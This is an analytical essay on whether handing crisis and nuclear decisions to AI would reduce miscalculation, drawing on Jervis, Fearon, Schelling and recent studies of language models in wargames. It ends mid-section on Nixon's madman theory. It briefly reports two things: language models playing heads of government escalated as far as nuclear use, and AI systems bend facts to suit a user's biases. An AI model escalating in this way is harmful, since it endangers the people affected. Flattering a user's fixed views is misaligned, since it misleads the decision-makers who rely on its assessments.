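# Does removing human emotion and bias from crisis decisions reduce miscalculation?

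## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An international crisis is a confrontation between states in which leaders see a high threat, little time and a real chance of war. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the standard example. Political scientists have long argued over how much leaders themselves add to the danger. One common view is that leaders misread the other side, overrate their own forces or act in fear or anger, and so end up in wars that a calmer or better-informed person would have avoided. If human failings do turn crises into wars, an obvious remedy is to give some of the work to capable AI systems.

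The argument for removing human emotion and bias from crisis decisions is that a machine does not tire, panic, take offence or have a career to protect. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the military version: AI models take in more data than people can, process it faster, and "can generate ideas without human bias or emotion". A commentary from the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, applies the argument to nuclear command, where processing information more accurately might reduce false alarms and perhaps prevent an accidental launch. Some Chinese analysts share this hope. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report saying that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each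 other and struggle to guess each other's intentions.

A state may have motives besides accuracy for adopting AI-enabled command. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, suggests that China's leadership might use it to bypass officers whose loyalty it doubts. Nouwens expects this would probably raise the risk of escalation, because nobody would understand well how the Chinese military made its decisions.

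*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley), an Air Force account, reports that in a 2025 US Air Force experiment, human staff needed around 19 minutes to draw up courses of action for a simulated battle, and 48% of their plans were viable. AI tools took under a minute, and the best of them reached 97%. In an earlier round, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while human staff took 16 minutes to produce three, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of the software's plans would not have worked. Both rounds involved matching aircraft, weapons and routes to targets, and an expert can check the answers to such problems. Crisis decisions usually depend on a different kind of question, such as whether a rival government will fight over an island.

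### What counts as an error

A misperception is a false belief about another side's intentions, strength or likely response. In 1950, as American troops advanced through Korea towards the Yalu River on the Chinese border, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said there was no danger of Chinese intervention, because the Chinese understood that the United States did not threaten them. China did intervene, and the political scientist Robert Jervis treats the episode as typical of how leaders with peaceful intentions assume that everyone else can see them. *War and Misperception* (Jervis, 1988) gives several more cases.

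A miscalculation is a choice that rests on a wrong estimate of the opponent, the odds or the consequences, and that the chooser would not have made with a correct estimate. The advance toward the Yalu was a miscalculation if Washington would have halted short of the river had it judged Beijing correctly. Many false beliefs do not produce miscalculations in this sense, because correcting them would not change the choice. Japan's leaders in 1941 wrongly thought the United States would be willing to fight a limited war and lose it. But Jervis argues that they did not need to expect victory to attack. Peace would have meant giving up their domination of China, which they equated with national survival. A better forecast of American behaviour might well have made no difference to their decision.

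Bias is an error of judgement that leans consistently in one direction. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased. If its readings instead vary by two kilos either way, it is only imprecise, and averaging a few of them reduces the error. Jervis estimates that states overrate the hostility of others more often than they underrate it, which would make this a bias. One reason is that threats are more dramatic than conciliatory acts. When the Soviet Union withdrew its troops from Finland after the Second World War, for example, hardly anyone in the West drew a conclusion from it.

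It is hard to tell whether someone has made an error. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart of the British Foreign Office concluded that Germany would rearm as fast as it could in order to overturn the existing order. He was right, yet Jervis sees no clear sign that he reasoned better or had more evidence than the officials who disagreed with him. Judgements about probability are even harder to check. If a leader thinks peace is nine times as likely as war, a single war does not prove that estimate wrong. Comparing human judgement with a machine's therefore requires either a great many cases or a close look at the reasoning, and real crises supply few cases.

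The remaining terms describe how states bargain under threat. Resolve is how much loss and risk a side will accept rather than give way; Japan's was high in 1941. Deterrence means preventing an action by threatening a response that would make it not worth taking, as when each Cold War superpower promised to answer a nuclear attack in kind. It depends on credibility, which is how strongly the opponent believes that a side will carry out its threat or promise. Brinkmanship is the riskier practice of gaining leverage by raising a shared danger of disaster that neither side fully controls, for instance by sending warships to manoeuvre close to an opponent's. Inadvertent escalation is a rise in violence that no leader intended, as would happen if two of those ships collided and their crews opened fire.

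Analysts often describe the possible moves in a crisis as an escalation ladder, ordered from concession to all-out nuclear war. The best-known version, by the strategist Herman Kahn, has 44 rungs. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ladder to five: no escalation, a threat of conventional force, use of conventional force, a threat of nuclear force, and use of nuclear force. The paper leaves open whether a conventional attack ranks below a nuclear threat, which is sensible because states may disagree about the order during a crisis. The nuclear taboo, a moral norm against any use of nuclear weapons, sets nuclear use apart from the other rungs. This taboo is distinct from fear of retaliation, since it may restrain a leader even when the enemy could not strike back.

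### The spiral and the deterrence model

Jervis contrasts two accounts of how misreading leads to war. In the spiral model, both sides fear attack, although they could settle their actual differences. One side arms or issues a threat to protect itself, and the other mistakes this for aggression and responds in kind. Because the first side knows its own motives were defensive, it reads the response as unprovoked hostility and concludes that it was not firm enough, but each round of firmness makes the conflict worse.

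The deterrence model starts with a state that wants more than it admits and probes to see what it can get. Its opponent makes a concession, hoping to satisfy it. The first state infers that threats work and makes new demands, and when its opponent finally warns that it will concede no more, the first state thinks the warning is a bluff. In this model, conciliation therefore makes things worse. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's earlier work, lists conciliation as the prescription for the spiral model and refusal to yield as the prescription for the deterrence model.

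Jervis links the spiral model to the First World War and the deterrence model to the Second, but warns that neither war fits its model well. July 1914 in particular is still in dispute.

The same mistake can therefore have opposite effects, depending on the rival. Suppose a government overrates its rival's hostility and builds more missiles than it needs. If the rival is frightened, the extra missiles will frighten it more and feed the spiral. If it was looking for an opening, it will find none, and the mistake may even have kept the peace. Underrating hostility tempts a rival that is looking for an opening, but gives two nervous states a chance to calm down. Richard Perle, later a US assistant secretary of defense, argued that America should arm when in doubt about Soviet intentions, because if the Russians turned out to be peaceful the only loss would be money. That is sound advice if the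 deterrence model holds, but it leaves out the risk that arming will feed a spiral.

A steady lean towards firmness or restraint, in a human or artificial decision-maker, can therefore be safer or more dangerous depending on the opponent. The MIT handout lists what one would have to find out about that opponent: whether it has aims beyond those it declares, whether it regards its own demands as legitimate, whether it is strong enough to assume that a concession was made out of fear, and whether the thing conceded would help it to take more. Rising tension alone does not show whether firmness or restraint would be safer. The United States and Japan traded increasingly harsh measures through the 1930s, which looks like a spiral, but in Jervis's reading the measures mostly revealed that the two countries wanted incompatible things. Jervis recommends a policy that combines threats with reassurance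 and will not fail disastrously if its assumptions are wrong, though he adds that neither governments nor scholars have really worked out how to do this.

### Three claims in one

The proposal to replace people with AI combines three claims: that bias causes miscalculation, that emotion causes miscalculation, and that AI has neither. Each could be true while the others are false.

Bias can occur without emotion. Acheson's mistake about China did not require anger or panic, and a calm person can still assume that others see his good intentions. Emotion does not always produce error either, since a leader who fears nuclear war has understood something about it. Elbaum and Panter, who favour military use of language models, still count the absence of emotion as a possible weakness in a crisis. Bargaining often requires leaders to see the situation as their opponent does, to grasp costs of war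 that are not material, or to slow matters down until tempers cool. If language models pick up human biases from the material they learn from, replacing people with them gains little, however much damage those biases do.

"Miscalculation" can lead to needless concession as well as needless war. A government that overrates its opponent's resolve gives way when it could have stood firm, and an unbiased adviser would correct that mistake by recommending confrontation. Jervis argues that if Britain and France had understood Hitler, they would have fought much earlier, while the balance favoured them. Hitler, in turn, might have found a way to fight them on better terms if he had understood them. Van Evera's lecture notes on the causes of war, *What Were They Thinking?*, make the general point that states unaware of their own insecurity may refrain from wars they would start if they knew the truth.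 Van Evera thinks misperception raises the risk of war more often than it lowers it, and in most of the standard examples it does raise the risk.

Some wars begin without any error. When Japan attacked Russia in 1904, its army put the chance of victory at fifty-fifty and its navy expected to lose half its forces. The government went ahead because Japan's military position was getting worse and victory would bring it influence over its neighbours. Conversely, a machine that always backed down would start no wars but would constantly make mistakes. Reducing error and reducing war are therefore different goals, and evidence that a system achieves one is not automatically evidence that it achieves the other.

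### Language models, advisers and delegates

Much of the recent evidence about AI in crises concerns language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A language model is an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and then answers, reasons and acts through language. Its developers start with a neural network, which is in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts the next word, or piece of a word, throughout the text, and a training program adjusts the numbers to make better predictions more likely. The trained model can continue a diplomatic cable or an angry rant with equal fluency.

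Developers then turn this raw predictor into an assistant. A common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the higher-rated kinds more frequent. RLHF can make a model more polite and less willing to recommend violence. It does not by itself make the model's estimates of a foreign government more accurate, because raters reward answers they like and may not know the truth. People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Liu, writing in the South China Morning Post, reports that the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has warned of AI systems that bend the facts to suit a user's biases, and called this a severe threat to the armed forces. If a general has a fixed idea about the enemy, such a system could repeat it with better arguments.

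How much harm this does depends on the AI's role. An AI adviser supplies assessments or options to a person who decides. Elbaum and Panter imagine a staff officer at the US military's European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. An AI delegate signals, negotiates or chooses actions on behalf of one side. American commanders make a similar distinction in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*, separating AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, from AI that controls it. *PLA Daily* has also long maintained that machines may sort data and draft options but cannot replace commanders. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this assurance will hold.

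Whether a model acts as a delegate or an adviser affects how to read the experiments. Many of them are wargames, in which players take the roles of decision-makers in an imagined conflict. A language model that plays a head of government is acting as a delegate, and models in some of these games have escalated as far as nuclear use. Officials who ask a model for a summary or a list of options are using it as an adviser, and they can ignore its output.

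### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues name them as the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea.

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that nuclear-armed states' statements on human control vary considerably in wording. The United States promises to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use, a promise it repeated in May 2026. Britain speaks of human political control. India told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control", and Pakistan says it supports the principle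 and urges the others to endorse it. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role. China's president, Xi Jinping, and President Biden jointly affirmed human control over nuclear use in 2024, but a Chinese white paper of November 2025 refers only to "relevant weapons systems". Saalman sees this as a return to an older, vaguer formula and notes that China has never made clear what it means by human control.

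The seven also do not share a definition. In American usage, a weapon has a human "in the loop" if a person must select and authorise the target, and a human "on the loop" if it can act without permission but a person can stop it. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear powers are not holding talks on how to implement or enforce the principle.

A state can keep the exact terms of its promise and still let AI influence the decision. A president with only minutes to decide reads a short assessment and picks from a short list of options. If software produced both, a human still makes the decision, but only from the options the software included. INSS's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the US National Defense University, describes AI systems as already filtering what commands see and shaping which options look feasible to them. The Arms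 Control Association, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, says that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, and that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

Most of these promises also cover only nuclear weapons. A crisis usually goes through mobilisations, blockades and conventional strikes before it becomes nuclear, and the promises covering those earlier steps are weaker. Saalman points out that the United States asks for "human judgement" over conventional weapons but "human control" over nuclear ones, although some of its aircraft can carry either kind.

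## Theory: what unbiased opponents would still get wrong

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of how wars can begin without any error of reasoning. It starts from the fact that war wastes lives and money, which the two sides could have kept by agreeing beforehand to whatever the war ends up settling.

In Fearon's illustration, two people can split $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win a war against B with probability p, and the war would cost A and B a and b, measured as shares of the prize. Both then prefer peace if A's share falls between p − a and p + b, an interval called the bargaining range.

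This result assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the two sides can divide the prize. Fearon doubts that many disputes are truly indivisible, because states can usually add money or concessions on other matters. The result also leaves out leaders who enjoy the benefits of war while their soldiers suffer the harm. Fearon thinks this cause of war is important but does not explore it.

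If a bargain normally exists, explaining a war requires showing both why a state expected to gain by fighting and why its opponent did not concede enough to avoid the war. Fearon finds two reasons for the second convincing: states have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, and they sometimes cannot commit to keeping a deal.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6 at a cost of 10, so war is worth 50 to A. B would win with probability 0.4, which is worth 40 before costs. If B is resolute, it puts the cost of war at 5, so war is worth 35 to it. If B is weak, it puts the cost at 25, so war is worth 15. B knows whether it is resolute or weak, but A does not. A makes a single offer, which B either accepts or answers with war.

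A bargain exists in both cases. Even against a resolute B, war is worth only 85 to the two sides together, so peace leaves another 15 to share. If A offers 35, B always accepts and A keeps 65. If A offers 15, a weak B accepts and A keeps 85, but a resolute B fights and A gets 50. If w is the chance that B is weak, A does better on average with the low offer when 85w + 50(1 − w) is greater than 65, or when w is above 3/7 (about 43%).

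| True chance that B is weak | A's belief | A's offer | Risk of war | A's average result | B's average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 15 | 40% | 71 | 23 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 15 | 70% | 60.5 | 29 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 35 | 0% | 65 | 35 |

In the first row, A has no bias. It knows the odds, makes the offer that serves it best, and still faces a 40% risk of war. If war comes, A will regret the offer, but it did not miscalculate the odds. *War Is in the Error Term* draws the general conclusion from this kind of model that the outbreak of a particular war is partly a matter of chance, and that explaining it is therefore like explaining why a coin came up heads.

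The second row shows what people usually mean when they blame war on overconfidence. With a correct estimate, A would have offered 35 and been certain of peace. Its optimism creates a 70% risk of war and leaves both sides worse off. An unbiased adviser would help here, and experiments on overconfidence offer evidence on how often leaders are in this position.

In the third row, A is too fearful and offers 35 when 15 would be the better offer given the odds. On average, this mistake leaves A 6 worse off and B 12 better off. An adviser who corrected it would help A but raise the risk of war from zero to 40%. Removing bias can therefore lower or raise the risk of war, depending on the direction of the bias.

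Some errors would change nothing, and Japan's in 1941 may have been like this. If the true chance is 0.6 and A believes it is 0.9, A makes the same offer as before, because both figures are above 3/7. *Arthur A. Stein. 1982. When Misperception Matters* (David, 2010) summarises the political scientist Arthur Stein's argument that misperception affects choices only in a narrow range of circumstances.

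A's choice also depends on the cost of war. If war cost A 30 instead of 10, the low offer would be better for A only when the chance of a weak B exceeded about 64%, so the unbiased A in the first row would choose peace. A state that expects a ruinous war has less reason to risk one, however uncertain it is about its opponent.

### Why A cannot just ask

If A knew which kind of B it faced, it could avoid the gamble by offering 15 to a weak B and 35 to a resolute one. Both would accept. But a weak B gains 20 by passing as resolute, so it will claim to be resolute, and A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves a version of this result for a model in which B's cost of war can take many values. In that model, letting B make a costless announcement first changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, unless A chooses its demands at random.

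A signal is convincing only if a weak state would not want to send it. To send such signals, states mobilise troops, sign alliances, station forces abroad or make public threats that would embarrass them if they backed down. Visible anger may serve the same purpose. But many of these steps are convincing because they make war more likely. A resolute state may rationally run a real risk of war to prove that it would fight, so an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding can start a war.

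Secrets about military strength can also cause miscalculation, as the 1904 war between Japan and Russia shows. Japan's leaders thought they had an even chance of winning, while Russia's thought they could almost certainly win and that Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. According to Fearon, most historians who have studied the case closely think that Japan would have compromised if Russia had. Russia's estimate was wrong, but Japan had good reason not to correct it. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have stopped the plan from working.

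### Promises that a stronger state will not keep

States can also fight when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B share 100 a year for two years. A would win a war this year with probability 0.3, but its new army will raise that to 0.9 next year. Each side loses 10 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130. If it waits, A can give it at most the whole 100 this year. A will have no reason to leave B anything next year, because war would then be worth only 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B. B therefore expects more from attacking now than the 100 it could get by waiting, so it attacks.

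Both sides could do better. War now is worth 50 to A. If A gave B the whole 100 this year and 40 next year, A would keep 60 and B would have 140. But by next year A will be strong enough to break the promise, and no court can make it pay. This is a commitment problem, and it is how Fearon explains preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one before the balance shifts. In Fearon's version the dispute goes on indefinitely, and B attacks if

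δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise, c is B's cost of war (counting one year's prize as 1), and δ, a number below 1, is the weight both sides give to next year relative to this one. Roughly, B attacks when it expects to lose a lot of power and war is not too expensive.

B has not misread A. It fears the peace it will have to accept later, not an attack by A. A better forecast can make war more likely. If B had not noticed A's new army, it would have expected war next year to be worth 60 to it, and would have accepted 70 this year instead of fighting.

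The same problem arises when the thing in dispute is a source of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they did not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed.

A large advantage in striking first can also make promises worthless. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost A 10 and B 5. A would win 70% of the time if it attacked first and 40% of the time if B attacked first. A surprise attack is then worth 60 to A and 55 to B. No division of the prize can give both sides that much, so at least one is always tempted to attack. Fearon doubts that this alone has caused many wars, but even a smaller first-strike advantage narrows the bargaining range and makes the other problems harder to solve.

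A rising state can ease the commitment problem by giving up part of its new strength to reassure the others, and European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the problem to a state that is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI. Its rival may attack first, so the leading state has to signal that it would not use the advantage to violate the rival's sovereignty. Unlike in Fearon's pure case, where all states know each other's motives, the rival also has to guess whether the leading state would show restraint, which adds hidden information to the commitment problem.

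### Can two rational sides both expect to win?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength. In the $100 example, if both players are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, so no split can satisfy them both. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. They disagree about whether it can cause war between rational states, because a rational state should treat its opponent's confidence as evidence about its own chances.

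In *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), Fey and Ramsay argued that mutual optimism cannot cause war between rational opponents. In their dice game, Alice and Bob each roll a die, see only their own number, and decide whether to bet that it is the higher one. The bet goes ahead only if both agree, and each then pays a small fee, so a tie loses money. Suppose Alice rolls a 4. Bob will not bet on a 3 or less, so if he agrees to bet, she can at best tie. Bob can work this out too, so neither bets on a 4. The same reasoning then rules out a 5. That leaves only a 6, which can only tie with another 6, so neither of them ever bets.

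Fey and Ramsay prove that, for the same reason, war is impossible if both sides have to choose it and either can insist on a negotiated settlement. The proof holds even if leaders have certain biases that make them ignore unwelcome information.

Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied in 2011 that a state, unlike someone offered a bet, cannot decline a war that its opponent prefers to the terms on offer. In one of their examples, the settlement gives one side 4/5 of the prize and the other 1/5, while war is worth 1/4 to each. The second side would rather fight, yet under Fey and Ramsay's rules the first can impose the settlement on it. Slantchev and Tarar use a game like the worked example above, except that A is unsure of B's military strength instead of B's tolerance for costs. They call A optimistic if it thinks the chance that B is weak is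 high enough to justify the low offer, and B optimistic if it is strong. In this game, war happens if and only if both are optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay had already objected to this kind of model. They argued that once B refuses the low offer, A knows that B is strong, so A is no longer optimistic when the war starts. A would like to offer more, and only the rules of the game prevent it. Slantchev and Tarar answer that if B's strength can take three or more levels, A may still be too optimistic after one refusal to raise its offer. They add that if A could always reopen talks and so prevent the war, it would never have to concede anything.

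Slantchev and Tarar's account of a crisis is more realistic, because a country under attack cannot simply choose to negotiate. But they defend a narrower claim than Blainey's. In their model, A needs to believe only that B is probably weak enough to make a low offer worth the risk, not that A itself will win.

Later work further weakens the link between optimism and war. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, argue that if either side can start a war, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor sufficient for war. Fey and Ramsay (2019), in *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory*, give an example in which two pessimists fight. Each country has a one-in-three chance of having a hidden vulnerability. A sound country beats a vulnerable one 65% of the time, and all other match-ups are even. Peace is worth 50 to each side. If war lowers each side's payoff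 by 10, war is worth 45 on average to a sound country, which should therefore prefer peace. But its decision matters only if the other side has not attacked. If only sound countries attack, a country that holds back must be vulnerable, and war against it is worth 55, more than peace. The same game has another equilibrium in which nobody attacks, so equally rational players with the same information could end up with either war or peace.

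Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, defends mutual optimism on different grounds. A state may fight because it cares intensely about the issue, even if it expects to lose. Its opponent therefore learns little about its military strength from its willingness to fight, and both sides can remain confident.

This may help explain a gap in the historical record. If leaders reasoned like Alice and Bob, some should have concluded from an opponent's firmness that their own chances of winning were lower than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He took the lack of cases as a sign that limited reasoning might matter more than military secrets in disagreements about strength. On Debs's account, leaders could be reasoning quite well and attributing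 the firmness to resolve.

### What better estimates could fix

A well-calibrated adviser would help most where leaders have the evidence but reason badly from it, as in the second row of the table. It could also point out what an opponent's refusal to back down implies about the opponent's strength, which leaders seem to neglect. If both governments used the same excellent system, they might stop disagreeing about how a new weapon would affect a battle. But they would give it different secrets, so they could still get different odds.

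Better intelligence helps more than better judgement, because an A that knew B's true resolve would never need to gamble. But B has reason to hide its resolve. When the chance that B is weak is 0.3, an uninformed A offers 35 whether B is weak or strong, while an informed A would offer a weak B only 15. Information can even hurt the side that receives it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes games in which an AI that knows the facts leaves the defender it advises worse off than no AI at all. The defender would do better if the AI could bind itself in advance to stay silent. Without that commitment, its silence is not credible, because it has an incentive to disclose the facts once it has seen them.

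More accurate observation may also reduce conflict less than expected. Andrew Kydd's earlier work on states that meet only once suggested that wars between two sides that both want security should become a small share of all conflicts as information improves. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) studies states that meet repeatedly and sometimes mistake a peaceful act for a hostile one. If the state that acted peacefully does not know about the mistake, a single misreading can start a long spiral of conflict. Such conflicts can remain likely even as the chance of a misreading shrinks towards zero. When both sides can see that a misreading has occurred, they eventually return to cooperation. A state with very accurate sensors may therefore still need to know how its rival interpreted its last move.

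## Theory: emotion as a source of credible threats

Nuclear deterrence rests on a threat that a leader would have no practical reason to carry out. Suppose an attack has already destroyed most of a country's cities. The surviving leader can still retaliate, but doing so would save nobody and might bring a second attack. A leader who weighs only the consequences would not retaliate, and an attacker who expects this has little to fear.

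Even a small chance of retaliation can deter an attack, though. Suppose the attacker gains 10 if the defender does not respond and loses 100 if the defender strikes back. If r is the chance of retaliation, attacking is worth 10(1 − r) − 100r on average, which is below zero when r is above 1/11, or about 9%. A one-in-ten chance that the defending leader will strike back in anger is therefore enough to deter the attack. If everyone knows that the leader is perfectly calm, the attacker expects no retaliation and gains by attacking. That attack would not be a miscalculation, because the attacker has judged the defender correctly.

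Anger can also make a leader retaliate for an attack that never happened. Suppose that once in 50 years, on average, a false alarm or an accident convinces the leader that the country is under nuclear attack. A leader who strikes back one time in ten would start a mistaken war once in 500 years on average, while one who always strikes back would start one every 50 years. With the payoffs above, the extra certainty makes a mistaken war ten times as likely without adding to deterrence. More certainty might be needed against a more ambitious enemy. If the attacker stood to gain 50, the chance of retaliation would have to be above one in three.

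A reputation for vengefulness can deter attackers, but a leader who really is vengeful is more likely to retaliate after a false alarm. The safest defender would therefore be a calm leader who seems vengeful. But rivals know that a calm leader has good reason to pretend, so they may not be convinced.

### Anger, revenge and promises

Being irrational, or seeming so, can be an advantage. Strategists call this the "rationality of irrationality" and associate the idea with the economist Thomas Schelling. His *The Art of Commitment* mentions patients in mental hospitals who threaten to cut their veins or set their clothes on fire unless they get their way, and who sometimes get it. It doesn't help the attendants to point out that the patients would suffer most.

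Daniel Ellsberg gave the first full account of the idea in a 1959 lecture, which *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (McManus, 2019) summarises. Ellsberg described two kinds of "convincingly mad" blackmailer. One is so unpredictable that the victim sees at least a 1% chance of any given action. The other is consistent but has unusual preferences, such as total indifference to the cost of war. Ellsberg later said he had meant this as a warning about America's adversaries, not as advice to its leaders.

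Other economists extended the argument from madness to ordinary emotions. Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), argued that anger can guarantee a threat and affection can guarantee a promise, because both lead people to follow through when self-interest alone would stop them. Robert Frank's *Passions Within Reason* (1988) gives the example of a man who owns a $200 briefcase. Taking a thief to court would cost him $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who thinks the owner is purely self-interested has no reason to fear a lawsuit. If the thief expects the owner to be angry enough to sue anyway, the owner keeps the briefcase without having to sue.

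Frank applied the same reasoning to guilt, which makes a person's promise worth trusting even when that person would gain by cheating. In a crisis, guilt could ease the commitment problems Fearon describes. Frank argues that other people must be able to recognise the emotion, partly from blushes and facial expressions that are hard to fake, but rival leaders in a crisis rarely see each other's faces.

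McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi (2017), in "Blunt Not the Heart, Enrage It", argue that the desire for revenge is what makes nuclear retaliation believable. People expect to enjoy striking back at someone who has hurt them, and this distorts how they weigh costs and benefits. They argue that revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, even though people who want revenge are not thinking about deterrence. Someone who stopped to ask whether revenge was worthwhile would be less frightening. Chimpanzees and bonobos also retaliate, which suggests that the underlying aggression is at least five to seven million years old.

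This may explain why some threats are easier to believe than others. Schelling observes in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that when Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had stayed up all night checking that it was the right policy, whereas declaring war on Germany for attacking Poland was a deliberate policy choice. States sometimes station a few advisers on an ally's territory to make their promise to defend it more convincing. McDermott, Lopez and Hatemi note that these advisers add little to the defence, but that their deaths would create the desire for revenge that the promise otherwise lacks.

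The evolutionary evidence makes a vengeful nuclear response plausible without showing how likely it is, and no leader has yet faced that choice. The wish to punish also varies between people. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) found that several psychological biases raised support for nuclear strikes, particularly among people with strongly punitive attitudes. With the payoffs above, however, even modest doubt that the defender would hold back is enough to deter an attacker.

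### Two climbers at a cliff

A threat to start a nuclear war is even harder to make believable than a threat to retaliate against a nuclear attack. Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war instead. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", also the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Schelling imagined two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, because both would fall. But either can step closer to the edge or dance on the loose gravel. Suppose each climber would lose 100 points by falling, while the first would lose 5 by giving in and the second would lose 10. The first will accept a risk of up to 5% to avoid giving in, and the second will accept up to 10%. If the second climber raises the risk to 6%, the first should concede. The climber who cares more about the dispute wins, and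 neither has to threaten to jump.

Pauly and McDermott (2023) argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that the American naval blockade of Cuba in 1962 raised the chance that someone would open fire, that a series of accidents made the danger more vivid, and that Khrushchev was less willing than Kennedy to tolerate it.

However, Pauly and McDermott think that Schelling's theory leaves out the people who decide. In his theory, the threat is believable because leaders may lose control of events. Yet after almost any accident, somebody still has a choice. If one side launches a missile by mistake, nuclear war begins only if the other side retaliates. Pauly and McDermott therefore replace Schelling's slippery slope with a series of ledges. A climber who slips lands on a lower ledge and must decide whether to climb back up or jump. A rational climber would always climb back, so a slip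 is frightening only because a shaken or furious climber might jump. Chance and choice can therefore coexist, and a leader can gain leverage from risk without giving up control of the weapons.

Pauly and McDermott describe three mechanisms that produce this risk: accidents, self-control and control of others.

Leaders can make accidents more likely by putting forces on alert or letting pilots fly dangerously close to enemy aircraft. Two common biases then affect how they respond to whatever happens. Leaders overestimate their own control over events, and they see the enemy as more united and disciplined than it is. The second bias can easily lead them to mistake a local commander's blunder for an order from the top.

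Problems of self-control arise when leaders keep the power to decide but use it in panic or anger, or in response to a false alarm. Diplomats have exploited this possibility. During the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, Henry Kissinger warned that Washington would not accept Soviet troops in the region. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, replied that in Moscow "they have become so angry, they want troops." In 1991 James Baker, the US secretary of state, told Iraq's foreign minister that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, "the American people would demand vengeance."

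Leaders lose some control over escalation when someone else can escalate for them. This may be an officer with advance authority to fire, an ally, or the enemy, which may respond to a limited attack with a much larger one. In 1757 the French general Montcalm warned the British at Fort William Henry that once his guns opened fire, he might be unable to restrain his Indigenous allies. The British held out for another week, then surrendered in return for safe passage. Montcalm's allies, who had expected plunder as their only pay, attacked the retreating column and caused dozens of casualties. His inability to control them made his warning accurate but also kept him from honoring his promise of safe passage.

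According to Pauly and McDermott, the game theorist Robert Powell argued that limited strikes will stay limited if both sides' nuclear forces can survive an attack and both leaders are rational and in control. Brinkmanship, which relies on threats that leave something to chance, then works only if somebody might commit a particular irrational act. Powell thought this act so implausible that such threats left nothing to chance. Pauly and McDermott agree that it would be irrational but think that anger, humiliation or fear makes it quite plausible. They also object that Powell's later model treats risk as something that grows by itself during a crisis, whereas leaders often choose to create it.

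Powell's conclusion follows if leaders never lose their tempers. It might describe two perfectly rational AI delegates better than two presidents, and brinkmanship between such delegates would be much less effective unless the machines were prone to faults. Pauly and McDermott's evidence does not settle whether the conclusion describes human leaders. Many of their examples of lost self-control come from wars without nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that other researchers have found few threats of this kind, apparently because leaders in a crisis try to stay in control, but reply that those researchers are looking in the wrong place. They may be right, but this makes the theory harder to test, because a leader who backs down for fear of a rival's temper has little reason to admit it.

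### Does it pay to seem mad?

Richard Nixon made the best-known attempt to use emotion as a threat. His "madman theory", as he called it, was to make North Vietnam believe that he was obsessed with communism and that nobody could restrain him when he was angry. In 1969 he sent eighteen bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace. He also instructed Kissinger to tell the Soviet ambassador that the president was "out of control".

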